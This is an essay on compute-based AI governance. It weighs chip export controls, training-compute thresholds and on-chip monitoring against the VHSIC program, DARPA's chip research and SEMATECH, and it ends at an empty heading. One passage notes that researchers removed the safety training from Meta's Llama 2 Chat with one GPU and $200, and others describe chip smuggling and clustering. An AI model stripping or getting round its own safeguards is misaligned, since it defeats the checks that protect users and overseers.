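# What past government chip programs reveal about the limits of compute-based AI governance

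## How governments try to govern AI through chips, and why older chip programs are evidence

Compute-based AI governance is the attempt to steer how people build and use artificial intelligence by controlling the hardware it runs on. "Compute" means both that hardware and the processing power it supplies. A government might pay for chip factories, ban exports of certain chips, or require a company to report to a regulator once it trains a model with more than a set amount of compute. Several governments have done at least one of these since 2022.

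Governments have tried much of this before. Between about 1980 and 2006, the United States and its allies used subsidies, a trade deal, embargoes and performance limits to steer the semiconductor industry, and the US government once tried to build a government function into the chip. Those programs have ended, so researchers can study how a limit on computer exports looked after fifteen years, which is not yet possible for AI chip controls.

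### Why chips look like the place to intervene

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) is the fullest statement of the idea. It has nineteen authors, from OpenAI, several universities and research institutes such as the Centre for the Governance of AI. They disagree about which policies are wise, but agree that compute is the easiest ingredient of an AI system to govern.

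The other ingredients are data, algorithms (the procedures a model uses to learn from data) and skilled people. Compute matters most at the frontier, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. By a count Sastry and colleagues cite, the compute that went into notable models doubled roughly every six months and grew 350-million-fold in thirteen years. Chips improved much more slowly, with the computing a dollar buys doubling every two years or a little longer. The rest of the growth came from developers spending more and connecting more chips together. They had good reason to, because researchers had found scaling laws, which show a model's prediction error falling smoothly along a power law as developers add compute, data and model size. Anyone who wants to build a frontier model therefore needs chips in bulk, so a government that can see or block bulk purchases has leverage over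 the model before it is built.

Much of the appeal of governing AI through chips also comes from the fact that they are physical objects. Datasets and algorithms are easy to copy and can't be recalled once published. The US government tried in the 1970s to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm and failed. Only one company can use a chip at a time, and whoever holds it can unplug it. Large numbers of chips are also hard to hide. A cluster of 20,000 H100s, a leading Nvidia AI chip when Sastry and colleagues wrote, draws more than 25 megawatts, not counting cooling. They admit that a data center could sit underground or inside another industrial plant, and that an inspector can't tell what is running in a data center just by finding the building.

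Few firms can make advanced AI chips. In 2020 the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had about 90 percent of the contract market for the most advanced generations of chips, and it depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. Nvidia had more than 90 percent of the market for designing the graphics processors (GPUs) used in AI data centers. By one estimate, AI chips were roughly 1 in 400,000 of all chips produced in 2022, so a rule could in principle cover every one of them without affecting people's laptops.

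Regulators can also count chips, and each chip has a rated speed. A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is a single piece of arithmetic, such as one multiplication, so a figure in FLOP measures the total work done. FLOP/s, or operations per second, measures speed. Rules use both units. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in 2023 and his successor rescinded, set a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations for training a model and a separate one of 10^20 operations per second for a computing cluster. At full speed, a cluster at that threshold would perform 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days. At a more realistic 30 percent of full speed, it would take about 39 days.

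Supporters compare chips with uranium, since both are hard to produce and feed a technology with peaceful and dangerous uses. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) takes the comparison furthest, grouping AI chips with the inputs to weapons of mass destruction and crediting export controls with helping to keep catastrophes from such weapons rare. Sastry and colleagues are more careful. Unlike chips, uranium gives off radiation that border inspectors can detect. A bigger difference is that once somebody publishes a model's weights (the numbers that training produces and that make up the model), a person of moderate skill can skip the compute-heavy training, whereas knowing how to design a bomb has often not been enough to get one.

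### Weak points in the case

Better algorithms get the same result from less compute every year, and cheaper hardware lowers the cost further. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, puts the gain in algorithmic efficiency at about 400 percent a year, so that a capability which is expensive today costs perhaps a tenth as much within twelve months. Sastry and colleagues reply that efficiency helps everyone, and that as long as more compute improves results, the developers with the most chips still reach new capabilities first. That seems right, but it limits what the policy can achieve. Controlling chips may affect when other people get a capability but have little effect on whether they get it, a possibility Sastry and colleagues raise in an appendix.

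Some dangerous capabilities need so little compute that a rule about large clusters would not cover them. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took fewer than 10^23 operations to train, about a hundredth of what GPT-4 took. Researchers removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 Chat with one GPU and $200.

People targeted by chip controls smuggle chips, rent them through cloud companies, or link many weaker chips so that they work as one powerful machine (clustering). Given enough time and motive, they build their own supply chain. Ball regards a rival supply chain as inevitable and thinks compute governance stops working as a tool of foreign policy once it exists. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) likewise argues that controls on chips and hardware alone will not prevent China from developing advanced AI further.

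At home, monitoring can expose private data and trade secrets, and powerful companies may get a strong regulator to serve their own interests. Any fixed number in a rule also goes out of date, so Sastry and colleagues want regulators to review such numbers at least once a year.

Most of these are predictions about how firms, officials and rivals will behave over a decade or two with a control in place, and engineering analysis cannot settle them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of mechanisms that designers could build into chips, lists among its limitations that it does not model who would support or oppose each one. The older chip programs are some of the best evidence on that subject.

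### Three levers

A government can fund capability at home. The CHIPS Act of August 2022 provided $52.7 billion for the American semiconductor industry (Steinfeld, 2025). Such money can go to research, factories, or computing time for universities that could not otherwise afford it. A government can also set trade rules so that domestic producers survive.

A government can use export controls to deny capability abroad. These controls legally require exporters to get a license before sending a listed item to certain places or people. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security runs the system, and whether an exporter needs a license depends on what the item is, where it is going, who will use it and for what. The exporter finds the item's classification number on the Commerce Control List and checks it against the destination and the buyer. Most commercial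 products that are not on the list need no license, according to the International Trade Administration's *US Export Licenses Navigating Issues and Resources*, though a suspect buyer or use can change that. Items include software and know-how. *Export controls on strategic computing* (3OHA, 2026) records that in June 2026 Anthropic cut off access to two new AI models after a US export directive restricted their use by foreign nationals.

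Most of the hard cases involve dual-use items. The bureau's regulations, in *"Dual use" and other types of items subject to the EAR*, apply the term to items that have civil applications as well as uses related to the military, terrorism or weapons of mass destruction. AI chips are among the clearest examples, and a licensing officer cannot tell from examining a chip what its buyer will compute.

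The United States also needs other producer countries to cooperate if it is to deny AI chips to a buyer. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) names Japan, the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea. The United States has revised its own controls repeatedly since October 2022, and it extended them again in November 2026 with a rule on sales to foreign data centers (Johnson 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). Officials use the term "foreign availability" for the extent to which a buyer can get a controlled item from suppliers the controls don't cover. When foreign availability is high, a license requirement mainly makes the exporter lose a sale.

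The remaining lever is a control threshold, which leaves the activity legal but attaches duties to anything above a measured level. EU law sets the threshold at 10^25 FLOP of training compute, and the Biden order set it at 10^26. Developers above the threshold must report, test or take precautions, and those below it owe nothing extra. Much of the attraction is that small companies and university laboratories avoid these duties, but the approach then depends entirely on the threshold.

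Governments often use more than one policy tool at a time. The United States passed the CHIPS Act two months before it imposed the first broad controls on AI chips, and its computer export rules in the 1990s used a performance threshold to decide which sales needed a license.

### Four questions to put to a chip program

People who ask whether an old program "worked" tend to talk past each other. Take CoCom, the committee through which the United States and its allies restricted technology sales to the Soviet bloc from 1949 to 1994. ChinaTalk's *The Cold War History of Export Controls* calls it the longest case study of high-tech export controls in geopolitical competition and judges that, for practical purposes, it worked. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) says the answer depends on the goal: CoCom clearly failed to stop the Soviet Union from being a peer military competitor, but it plausibly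 helped the West keep a technical lead. Both readings can be right. Narrower questions get further:

1. Did the program change what chips could do, or who made them?
2. How much leaked?
3. Who captured it?
4. How long did its measure of performance stay valid?

Judging a chip program's effects means guessing what would have happened without it. That is hard because chips kept getting faster throughout the period, with or without a given subsidy.

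Leakage happens when a controlled capability reaches people a government meant to keep it from, whether through smuggling or by legal means. CEPA's *H200 A Perspective on Export Control Failures* notes that buyers could get around the computer limits of the 1990s by combining lower-performance chips that needed no license. Leaked technology is useful only to those who can put it into production and improve on it, an ability called absorption. *Hard Then, Harder Now* blames the Soviet lag on poor absorption more than on lack of access.

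Capture means bending a program's aims, rules or benefits toward the firms or agencies involved in it. This can happen without corruption. Ball points out that in technical fields, companies usually know more than the regulator, who ends up deferring to them. Agencies also bend programs. In the early 1980s DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, wanted money for a large computing and AI program, the Strategic Computing Initiative. Its director, Robert Cooper, had been to Japan and thought the Japanese were far behind, but he played up the Japanese threat in private talks with members of Congress, who approved the money. "We trundled out the Japanese as the arch-enemies," he later admitted, in a history of the program quoted in Glickman's *AI and Tech Industrial Policy*. Glickman also warns against reducing the whole period to corporate capture, since agencies that carried the risk of new technology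 got board seats and a say in its design in return.

The question about measurement applies to any rule with a numerical threshold. Such a rule may miss a new danger that falls below the threshold, or keep restricting something that anyone can now buy. Ball adds that a threshold set at today's frontier will eventually cover ordinary models from small firms that lack the means to comply.

Analysts of computer exports asked similar questions in the 1990s. *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*, a Stanford study, set three conditions for an effective control: some important security problem must require fast computers, some country of concern must be able to exploit them, and the computers must have features that make control feasible. Much of Sastry and colleagues' argument is that AI chips have such features. An earlier Stanford study, *Building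 on the Basics*, had already found that exports of certain computer systems could not be controlled effectively.

### The cases

The history relevant to governing AI starts around 1980, when the Pentagon could no longer steer the chip industry as a leading customer. Glickman writes that in the late 1970s, civilians began buying vastly more chips than the military did, and companies turned toward the larger market. The Pentagon then needed other ways to influence the industry. Governments are in much the same position with AI, because private companies hold most of the compute.

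Three programs offer evidence on government efforts to strengthen domestic chipmaking. The Pentagon's Very High Speed Integrated Circuits program, from 1980 to 1990, paid companies to develop faster chips for weapons. SEMATECH, a consortium of American chipmakers with federal funding, aimed to repair the country's chip manufacturing. The US–Japan Semiconductor Agreement of 1986 had a similar aim but worked through prices and market share. The CoCom embargo and its effect on the Soviet chip industry offer long-term evidence on denying technology to a rival. American limits on computer exports, from the 1990s to 2006, also denied technology but used a threshold based on measured performance, which makes them the closest precedent for today's AI chip rules.

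The Clipper chip of 1993 differs from the other cases because the duty was built into the hardware. It was an encryption device that let the government recover the keys to private conversations. Proposals to build monitoring into AI chips revive the idea. Ball objects that they would amount at the least to a security hole by government order, an objection Clipper's critics would have recognized. The same four questions apply to the two present-day cases, American export controls on AI chips and legal thresholds based on training compute, although neither has been in place long enough for all four to be answered.

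## The Pentagon's Very High Speed Integrated Circuits program, 1980 to 1990

In the 1960s the US Defense Department bought more than 70 percent of the integrated circuits sold in the United States and supplied much of the money for research on them. By 1978 commercial customers were buying more than 90 percent, even though the military's purchases had grown. These figures come from *Very High Speed Integrated Circuits* (1990), the VHSIC Program Office's final report. The Pentagon tried to regain some influence over chips through the VHSIC program, which ran from March 1980 to September 1990 and cost about $918 million.

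The Pentagon weakened its position further by scattering its orders across the industry. After qualifying for commercial sale, most chips it wanted also had to pass separate military tests on a low-volume production line. By 1980 many weapon systems carried chips ten or more years behind those in commercial products, and the gap was widening. Buying commercial chips would not close the gap, because most could not withstand the temperatures and radiation that military equipment must survive. Evidence was also growing that Soviet weapons were beginning to use sophisticated circuits.

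VHSIC was supposed to give weapon designers military-grade chips at the same time as commercial customers got theirs. Critics faulted it for failing to rescue American chipmakers from Japanese competition, which was not its purpose. The Defense Science Board's *Optimal Planning and Execution of DOD VLSI Activities* (1982), a review by outside advisers to the Pentagon, answered that military needs were the right test. That seems fair, and it leaves the fairly narrow question of whether weapons got better chips and got them sooner.

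### The targets

Planners wanted chips with features half a micron wide (a micron is a millionth of a meter) and a clock rate of 100 megahertz, or 100 million cycles a second. They added an easier interim goal of 1.25 microns and 25 megahertz, partly so officials could stop halfway if the work went badly.

Smaller features and a faster clock both let a chip do more, so the program office combined them in a single figure, the functional throughput rate:

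functional throughput rate = (number of logic gates × clock rate) ÷ chip area

A gate is a circuit that performs one logical step, such as outputting a 1 only when both of its inputs are 1. The interim target was 5 × 10^11 gate-hertz per square centimeter, which a chip running at 25 megahertz meets with 20,000 gates per square centimeter. The final target was 10^13, which takes 100,000 gates per square centimeter at 100 megahertz. The second generation therefore had to be twenty times better than the first, with five times the density and four times the speed.

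The Defense Science Board noticed that a tiny chip with few gates could score as well on this measure as a large one that did far more work, because the rate was per unit of area. The board wanted the office to pair the figure with a minimum chip size or complexity.

In Phase 0, nine companies spent most of 1980 drawing up plans, at a cost of $10.5 million. In May 1981 six of them (Honeywell, Hughes, IBM, Texas Instruments, TRW and Westinghouse) won Phase 1 contracts worth $167 million to make the 1.25-micron chips and show them working in "brassboards", engineering prototypes of subsystems such as sonar processors. Honeywell, IBM and TRW went on to the half-micron chips of Phase 2 in late 1984. Phase 3, which ran alongside, paid for supporting research in some 59 early projects, on subjects such as packaging and lithography (the process that prints circuit patterns onto silicon).

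### Where the money went

The program's planners had expected to spend much less. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Microelectronics Research and Development* (1986), a background paper for Congress, put the original budget at roughly $200 million over ten years. By May 1981 the estimate was $339 million, and by February 1984 the Pentagon had approved $781 million. The General Accounting Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, found that about three-quarters of the increase came from two subsidies that had not been in the 1981 budget (GAO 1985).

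One subsidy, of $192 million, was for manufacturing. Early estimates put the yield, the share of finished chips that work, below 2 percent, and the price at about $5,000 a chip. The Pentagon wanted to raise the yield to 10 percent and cut the price to $500 by 1987. It expected the price to fall to $1,500 without any subsidy, as contractors gained experience. If the subsidy saved the further $1,000 a chip, the $102 million portion aimed directly at yields would pay for itself only after the military had bought about 102,000 chips. GAO noted that the demand assumed in the Pentagon's estimates had not yet appeared.

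The other subsidy, $148 million, went to weapon system developers to persuade them to try the chips. In 1983 the Pentagon asked the armed services to nominate systems for this money, and they nominated more than 100. Only a few developers had committed to using VHSIC chips without the subsidy. Most of those who took the money promised only to build a VHSIC design and compare it with an alternative. Pentagon officials said in defense that no sensible manager would make a weapon depend on an unproven component, and that the services were contributing two dollars for every dollar from the VHSIC program.

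Both points are reasonable. The Defense Science Board had warned in 1982 that the greatest risk was a "sluggish or incomplete implementation" of working chips, and had asked for about $50 million a year to prevent that. Still, officials were now paying to create demand for a product whose whole justification was that the military badly needed it.

The program also shows some evidence of capture. The Pentagon began subsidizing yields before the six contractors had met their original obligation to develop production methods with consistent yields, and it wanted to keep all six production lines going. After GAO's criticism, it agreed to tie further payments to progress. GAO also advised against spending another $62.2 million on weapon developers. The Pentagon disagreed, Congress favored more money, and GAO closed the recommendation as not implemented.

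### What the contractors delivered

TRW made the first fully working chip, a switch, in February 1983. By December 1984 the contractors had produced only about half of the 29 planned Phase 1 types, most of them in small numbers. Only IBM had demonstrated its prototype on schedule, in May 1984, and GAO expected three other contractors to be about 18 months late. The contractors eventually finished all 29 types. Yields on their pilot lines ranged from under 10 percent, which is marginal for production, to over 70 percent.

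Phase 2 produced nine more chip types. IBM demonstrated four half-micron chips in a sonar processor in December 1988. A year later TRW demonstrated a "superchip", made by Motorola, with more than four million transistors. Over half of them were spares that the chip could switch in to replace faulty parts. The VHSIC Program Office's summary counted the superchip among its successful 100-megahertz chips, but the office's own timeline lists it as running at 12 megahertz in that demonstration. Under the 1982 plan, everything was to be finished by 1986, but Honeywell's demonstration was still scheduled for the month the program closed.

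The number of weapons that used the chips depends on what counts as use. The program helped pay for about 27 demonstrations in military systems, and one former official counted more than 40 programs that had designed, or were designing, VHSIC technology into future products. The office's two examples of systems about to enter production were a radar processor for the F-16 fighter and a standard airborne computer, the AN/AYK-14. The airborne computer is the strongest evidence for the program. Its designers replaced 13 types of chip with five, cut the cost of chips for the prototype from $2.55 million to $650,000, and reached a prototype in 30 months, compared with 42 for the previous version.

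After ten years, VHSIC had only two systems on the verge of production. Larry Sumney, the program's first director, blamed the Pentagon's procurement process, in which a weapon takes about a decade to develop regardless of which chips are available. VHSIC's budget could do little to shorten that process.

### Compared with the commercial market

Commercial chips kept improving in the meantime. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, the smallest features on chips in production in March 1986 were one to two microns wide. Phase 1's 1.25 microns, which had looked advanced in 1980, now fell within that range. The office also noted that commercial laboratories were working toward feature sizes similar to VHSIC's for their own reasons. But commercial firms wanted cheap chips in huge volumes, while the Pentagon wanted small batches of highly specialized ones.

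The VHSIC Program Office maintained that its contractors had prototype chips of both generations before equivalent commercial chips were due to enter production. This claim is weaker than it looks, because prototypes normally come before production. The office also acknowledged that its targets were within what the leading companies were already trying to develop. It had hoped to speed up that work and direct some of it toward military uses.

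The most specific estimate of the speed-up is from Leonard Weisberg, who helped start VHSIC at the Pentagon and later became a vice president at Honeywell, one of its main contractors. He thought the program had brought advanced military chips forward by three to five years, though both roles gave him an interest in the answer. By his account, Honeywell put about $300 million into chips, nearly three times what it received from VHSIC, and sped up one design-software project by almost two years to meet the program's needs. A company that spends that much of its own money probably expected to need the technology anyway, so it is hard to credit the government with all of the result. GAO similarly pointed out that nobody knew what the market would have done without the subsidies.

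Outside scholars were more interested in how the Pentagon had got competing companies to cooperate. Fong (1986), in *The potential for industrial policy*, treated VHSIC as evidence in the American debate over whether government should guide industry. Officials and companies had planned the program together, many firms took part, and several worked in teams. Fong attributed this cooperation to the choice of technologies, the use of private advice, protection for companies' trade secrets, and the avoidance of fights over who would gain at whose expense, rather than to military ties alone. The program also used competition between firms.

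This is good evidence about how to organize such a program. It is weaker evidence about whether the chips were worth the money, because Fong published four years before the program ended. William Perry, a former Pentagon research chief who had led the 1982 review, was disappointed in 1987 that VHSIC had only partly brought commercial chipmakers and weapons contractors together. Sumney disagreed, arguing that forced partnerships had grown into real ones and set a pattern for later cooperation. He also thought VHSIC had kept in business the American lithography suppliers that SEMATECH later set out to support.

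### Export controls on the program's own results

Congress attached a condition to the first VHSIC funding to keep the program's technology under the State Department's arms-export rules, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), where they applied, until the technology was no longer sensitive enough to need them. At the time, ITAR covered only chips designed specifically for military use. General-purpose chips came under the Commerce Department's separate system, even when companies built them to military specifications.

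The program office responded by turning its engineering target into a legal threshold. The arms rules would cover any VHSIC chip that was designed for military signal and image processing and exceeded 10^11 gate-hertz per square centimeter, a fifth of the Phase 1 goal. The Pentagon sent this wording to the State Department in December 1981, and it entered the regulations three years later.

The Pentagon's policy staff wanted to classify the whole program. The research staff thought that would drive up costs and keep the technology from American companies and close allies. The Secretary of Defense sided with the policy staff, but top industry executives objected and the policy staff partly gave way. A compromise in March 1986 put unclassified VHSIC information under safeguards much like those for classified material. Few contracts ever followed the compromise, according to the VHSIC Program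 Office, which by 1989 was trying to have it canceled.

It is hard to tell how many companies these rules deterred. Weisberg wrote that Honeywell knew a contract would bring Pentagon restrictions and the loss of "some proprietary advantage", but bid anyway. Raytheon and Harris signed contracts that paid them nothing so they could share information with the program. More than a dozen other companies developed similar abilities with their own money. This suggests that firms with a large defense business could tolerate the controls. Companies that sold most of their chips to civilian customers around the world presumably had more to lose. The Defense Science Board observed that some of the industry's technical leaders were not taking part, though that alone does not show the export rules kept them away.

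The effect on those who wanted to use the results is a little clearer. Companies outside the six had only limited access to the chips and design facilities at first, though GAO attributed this mainly to a shortage of chips. Civilian uses came late. Sumney's example of "one of the first commercial applications" was a desktop supercomputer that a Johns Hopkins laboratory demonstrated in 1989.

The Defense Science Board had proposed a more selective approach. It wanted the tightest controls on dual-use technology to cover "recipes", meaning design and manufacturing know-how that a rival could not work out by taking apart a finished chip. Chips with substantial civilian uses would stay under the ordinary Commerce Department rules, and basic university research would be free of controls. The board accepted that some knowledge would leak this way, but it thought that cutting talented researchers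 off from one another was riskier, because open research was one reason the United States was ahead of the Soviet Union.

By 1990 the program office no longer saw a reason to single out VHSIC chips. The technology had spread through American industry, and buyers could get comparable chips in Europe and the western Pacific. Officials were considering deleting the threshold, which had entered the regulations less than six years earlier.

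### VHDL

VHSIC's most durable product is the VHSIC Hardware Description Language, or VHDL, which engineers still use to design chips. Yet the program's 1981 budget had no separate line for design software.

Design was becoming a serious obstacle when the program started. By Sumney's figures, design cost $100 to $200 a gate in 1980, so a chip with 20,000 gates could take more than $2 million and two years to design. The Phase 1 contractors wrote software to help, but hardly anyone else adopted it because it depended on each company's proprietary programs. The Pentagon then asked for bids on a complete design system, but dropped the plan after reading them because the system would have cost more than the Pentagon could afford and commercial software was improving quickly. The military still lacked a common way to write down a design.

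A workshop in 1981 sketched the language that became VHDL. In July 1983 the Pentagon hired the software company Intermetrics, with IBM and Texas Instruments, to develop it. An engineer uses VHDL to describe what a circuit contains and how it should behave. Software can then simulate the circuit before anyone makes it and generate tests for the finished chip. The same description lets a second manufacturer make the chip, or the military replace it decades later, after the original has gone out of production.

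The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, a professional body that sets technical standards, adopted VHDL in December 1987. The Pentagon required VHDL descriptions for new application-specific digital chips designed after September 1988. Officials had exempted information about the language from the arms-export rules in January 1984, six months after hiring Intermetrics. VHDL was therefore free of most of the restrictions on the chips. It also cost almost nothing to copy, and commercial engineers had the same design problem as military ones. By 1990 the cost of some designs had fallen below a dollar a gate. Sumney credited VHSIC with a significant part of that fall, "but by no means all".

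### DARPA's open design research

While VHSIC paid large contractors to build particular chips, DARPA paid mostly universities to work out how to design complex chips in general, a field then known as very large-scale integration (VLSI). The Office of Technology Assessment put DARPA's spending at about $12 million a year for basic research, plus $6 million for automation and fast production. VHSIC averaged about $92 million a year.

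Part of the $6 million went to MOSIS, a shared fabrication service. A student or professor designed a circuit on a computer at home and sent the design over a network to a manufacturing site, which made the chip. Universities could therefore teach and experiment with real chips without owning a factory. By 1980, an up-to-date production line could cost more than $50 million.

DARPA did not have to guess which chips would matter. One project it supported, the Cosmic Cube at the California Institute of Technology, was a parallel computer, which divides a job among many processors. Intel added its own money and was turning the design into a commercial machine by 1986. But a university experiment could not supply weapon designers with radiation-proof chips on a guaranteed basis, and VHSIC did eventually produce chips of that kind.

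### Gallium arsenide and MIMIC

The government had more room to lead in gallium arsenide, a semiconductor that is an alternative to silicon for some uses. Gallium arsenide chips are typically faster, use less power and withstand radiation better, but they are harder to make because the material is brittle and has more defects. In the mid-1980s the big commercial chipmakers, such as Intel and Advanced Micro Devices, worked in-house only on silicon. The military was willing to put up with the difficulties of gallium arsenide because it wanted fast, radiation-resistant chips, particularly for use in space.

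In 1982, after paying for six years of basic research on gallium arsenide, DARPA decided to fund pilot production lines for digital chips made from it. Few others were working on such chips then. Within a few years, the Office of Technology Assessment counted three new commercial ventures that had come out of the work, and it found large programs at government agencies, companies and universities where there had been a handful of isolated projects. DARPA's interest may have helped convince AT&T's Bell Laboratories that the field deserved a major effort, and IBM turned to gallium arsenide at about the same time. Yet hardly any experts expected gallium arsenide to displace silicon in most products.

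In 1986 the Pentagon announced a program modeled on VHSIC for a different kind of gallium arsenide chip, which became the Microwave and Millimeter Wave Monolithic Integrated Circuits (MIMIC) program. These chips handle the very high-frequency signals used in radar and communications, and they put devices that engineers would otherwise wire together on one piece of material. A couple of companies already sold such chips, but the market was small. The Office of Technology Assessment wrote about MIMIC just after the announcement, so its account covers the case for the program but does not cover how well the money was spent.

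### When a government can steer

The Pentagon was in a much weaker position with VHSIC, which dealt with silicon, than with its gallium arsenide work. It accounted for 7 percent or less of the silicon market and was paying companies to move in a direction they were already taking. At most, it could reasonably hope to speed them up and get some features that civilian customers did not want, such as resistance to radiation. Gallium arsenide had no large commercial business to keep up with, so a fairly small amount of public money could change what other laboratories chose to work on.

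VHDL and MOSIS show that a small customer can have wide influence if it pays for something the whole industry lacks. A shared language or fabrication service becomes more useful as more people adopt it, and the government can bring about that adoption without buying most of the chips. But the government cannot direct such tools toward its own purposes for long, since rivals can use a published standard too.

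With AI chips, governments today are closer to the Pentagon's position in silicon. A government that wanted a feature commercial buyers had no use for would have to keep paying for it or require it by law. The Pentagon stopped paying for silicon research when VHSIC ended, apart from a few narrowly targeted DARPA projects. The Advisory Group on Electron Devices, a panel that advised the Pentagon's research chiefs, reported that the program had absorbed virtually all of the department's money for such research in the 1980s. The military bought more and more commercial chips but no longer spent anything to adapt them to its needs.

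## The SEMATECH consortium and domestic chip production

SEMATECH, short for "semiconductor manufacturing technology", was a research consortium that fourteen American chipmakers and computer companies formed in 1987 to catch up with Japan. The Defense Department paid about half of the consortium's budget of roughly $200 million a year until fiscal 1996. The earlier VHSIC program had paid for better chips for weapons without trying to help the commercial industry. With SEMATECH, the Pentagon was trying to save that industry because the military had come to depend on it.

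### How Japan took the lead

American chipmakers' trouble began with dynamic random access memory (DRAM), the chips that hold a computer's working data. One company's DRAM is much like another's, so makers compete mainly on cost. In the mid-1970s, Japan began a major program to build up its chip industry. *The Tunnel at the End of the Light*, in Issues in Science and Technology, recounts American companies' complaints that government help allowed Japanese firms to develop DRAMs and then sell them below cost. Intel, an early leader in DRAMs, gave up the business in 1985, the year Japan overtook the United States as the world's largest producer of semiconductors. Gordon Moore, one of Intel's founders, later told a National Academies meeting that his colleague Andy Grove called the charts of the period "X curves" because the falling American line crossed the rising Japanese one.

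In February 1987 a Defense Science Board task force compared the United States and Japan across a range of chip products and processes. Japanese companies led in 12 and had caught up in another 8. The task force warned that American weapons relied on superior technology and that the United States was losing that superiority. American chip companies incorporated SEMATECH that August, and in December Congress authorized the Pentagon to match their contributions with up to $100 million a year. DARPA took over supervision in April 1988.

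SEMATECH's members were Advanced Micro Devices, AT&T, Digital Equipment, Harris, Hewlett-Packard, IBM, Intel, LSI Logic, Micron, Motorola, National Semiconductor, NCR, Rockwell and Texas Instruments. Together they had about 80 percent of American chipmaking capacity, according to GAO's *Lessons Learned From SEMATECH* (1992). Each paid 1 percent of its chip sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million. They also lent the consortium more than half of the 400 technical staff at its site in Austin, Texas. Congress wanted industry to lead and limited the Pentagon's power to change the research program. DARPA officials attended board meetings, but the agency was not a member.

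### From production processes to equipment

SEMATECH first planned to spend more than 80 percent of its budget in-house. It would build a factory in Austin, develop advanced production methods there and pass them on to members. DARPA doubted the plan, and before it released money in May 1988, it got SEMATECH to agree to spend at least 20 percent of its budget on outside research.

In 1989 an internal SEMATECH study found that members intended to buy less than 40 percent of the equipment for their most advanced factories from American suppliers. GAO's *SEMATECH's Efforts to Strengthen the U.S. Semiconductor Industry* (1990) shows that nine of the world's ten largest makers of chipmaking equipment were American in 1979, but only four were in 1989. SEMATECH therefore gave American suppliers priority. It raised planned 1990 spending on outside research from $84 million to $137 million, about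 60 percent of its budget, and dropped its work on testing and packaging chips. By 1992 it was using only about 60 percent of its factory's capacity.

This second purpose was easier for rivals to agree on. Chipmakers compete largely on their production processes, so a company with high yields gains little by teaching its methods to the others. The members also made different products. But they bought many of the same machines, and a more reliable machine would save all of them money without exposing anyone's process. They could also share the cost of testing equipment and agree on common standards for it. They may have overrated the value of secrecy, though. Several members told GAO that, once they started talking, they found they had been protecting similar trade secrets and struggling with similar problems.

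The suppliers needed better relations with American chipmakers as well as money. GAO asked senior executives at 31 suppliers to score the causes of their industry's decline from 1 to 10. They gave the high cost of capital 7.9 and poor relations with American chipmakers 7.4, but unfair foreign pricing only 4.2. Executives at 21 companies said their customers did not share data on how the machines performed. In June 1990, SEMATECH's members agreed to share this data, along with their plans and some development costs. About half of the 31 executives still doubted that SEMATECH would significantly strengthen the supply industry.

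The new purpose also made it harder to keep the benefits in the United States. At first, suppliers that developed equipment with SEMATECH's help could sell it only to members for a year. They objected because Japan was buying 42 percent of the world's chipmaking equipment, and they could hardly survive without selling there. In 1991 SEMATECH reduced the members' privilege to a right to order first. Suppliers could then sell to anyone, including the members' Japanese competitors.

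Companies that SEMATECH helped could also be sold to foreign buyers. Semi-Gas Systems, an American company, improved the purity of its gas-handling equipment tenfold in a joint project with SEMATECH. SEMATECH's chief administrative officer thought this put the company at least two years ahead of the rest of the world. In April 1990, its parent company agreed to sell it to Nippon Sanso of Japan.

### The effect on members' research

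*High-tech R&D subsidies* (Irwin and Klenow, 1996) is the best-known attempt to measure SEMATECH's effect. Irwin and Klenow asked whether membership made companies spend more or less on research. Spending should rise if members were committing one another to research that benefits the whole industry and that each would otherwise leave to others. It should fall if they were sharing work that each had been doing separately.

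The sharing explanation can be put in a simple model:

effective research = own research + θ × SEMATECH's total spending

θ is the value to a member of a dollar spent at SEMATECH, relative to a dollar spent in its own laboratory. Suppose fourteen members with equal sales each pay 1 percent of their sales in dues, and the government matches the total. SEMATECH's budget then equals 28 percent of one member's sales. A member could cut its own research by 28θ percent of sales and be no worse off. Its total research spending, including dues, would fall by (28θ − 1) percent of sales.

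Irwin and Klenow collected accounts for 71 American companies from 1970 to 1993, including six of SEMATECH's fourteen members. They compared research spending as a share of sales at members and non-members, controlling for each company's usual level, its age, its spending the year before and industry-wide swings. Membership was associated with a drop in that share of between 1.0 and 1.8 percentage points. Using 1.4 points as a typical drop, they calculated that members, who spent $2.2 billion on research in 1991, would have spent about $2.5 billion without SEMATECH. The $300 million saving equaled 9 percent of the industry's research spending.

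This cut was relative to what members would otherwise have spent. Their average research spending rose after 1988, from 10.5 to 11.4 percent of sales, but non-members' spending rose much faster, from 7.4 to 11.3 percent. The saving benefited members, who could get the same knowledge for less, but it weakens the case for a subsidy, because companies already have a reason to pay for something that saves them money.

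In the model, a drop of 1.4 points makes θ about 0.086, meaning that each dollar spent at SEMATECH replaced nearly nine cents of research at each of fourteen companies, or about $1.20 in total. Without the government's half of the funding, each member would have paid dues of 1 percent of sales and saved about 1.2 percent, so joining would have been barely worthwhile.

In *SEMATECH Revisited*, Flamm and Wang reanalyzed the data behind these figures and could not reproduce many of the results. The published article had swapped two sets of results, and 12 of its 71 companies neither made nor designed chips. Flamm and Wang added 46 companies and five more years of data, and tried several versions of the calculation. Most versions still suggested that SEMATECH had somewhat reduced its members' research spending, but the margins of error were very large.

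They also disputed the reasoning. Two companies might each need the results of three preliminary projects before starting on their own products, but be unable to afford all three alone. If they split the cost, both may go ahead, in which case sharing increases total research. A fall in spending also does not settle whether a subsidy was justified, since an invention can be worth more to society than its inventor can charge for it.

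Flamm and Wang put more weight on what happened after the subsidy ended. Members kept paying, and paid more than before. In 1999 the consortium reorganized as International SEMATECH, with five foreign companies among its thirteen members. The companies evidently thought membership was worth the money, but that does not establish whether taxpayers got a good return in the years when they covered half the cost.

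### The recovery of the American industry

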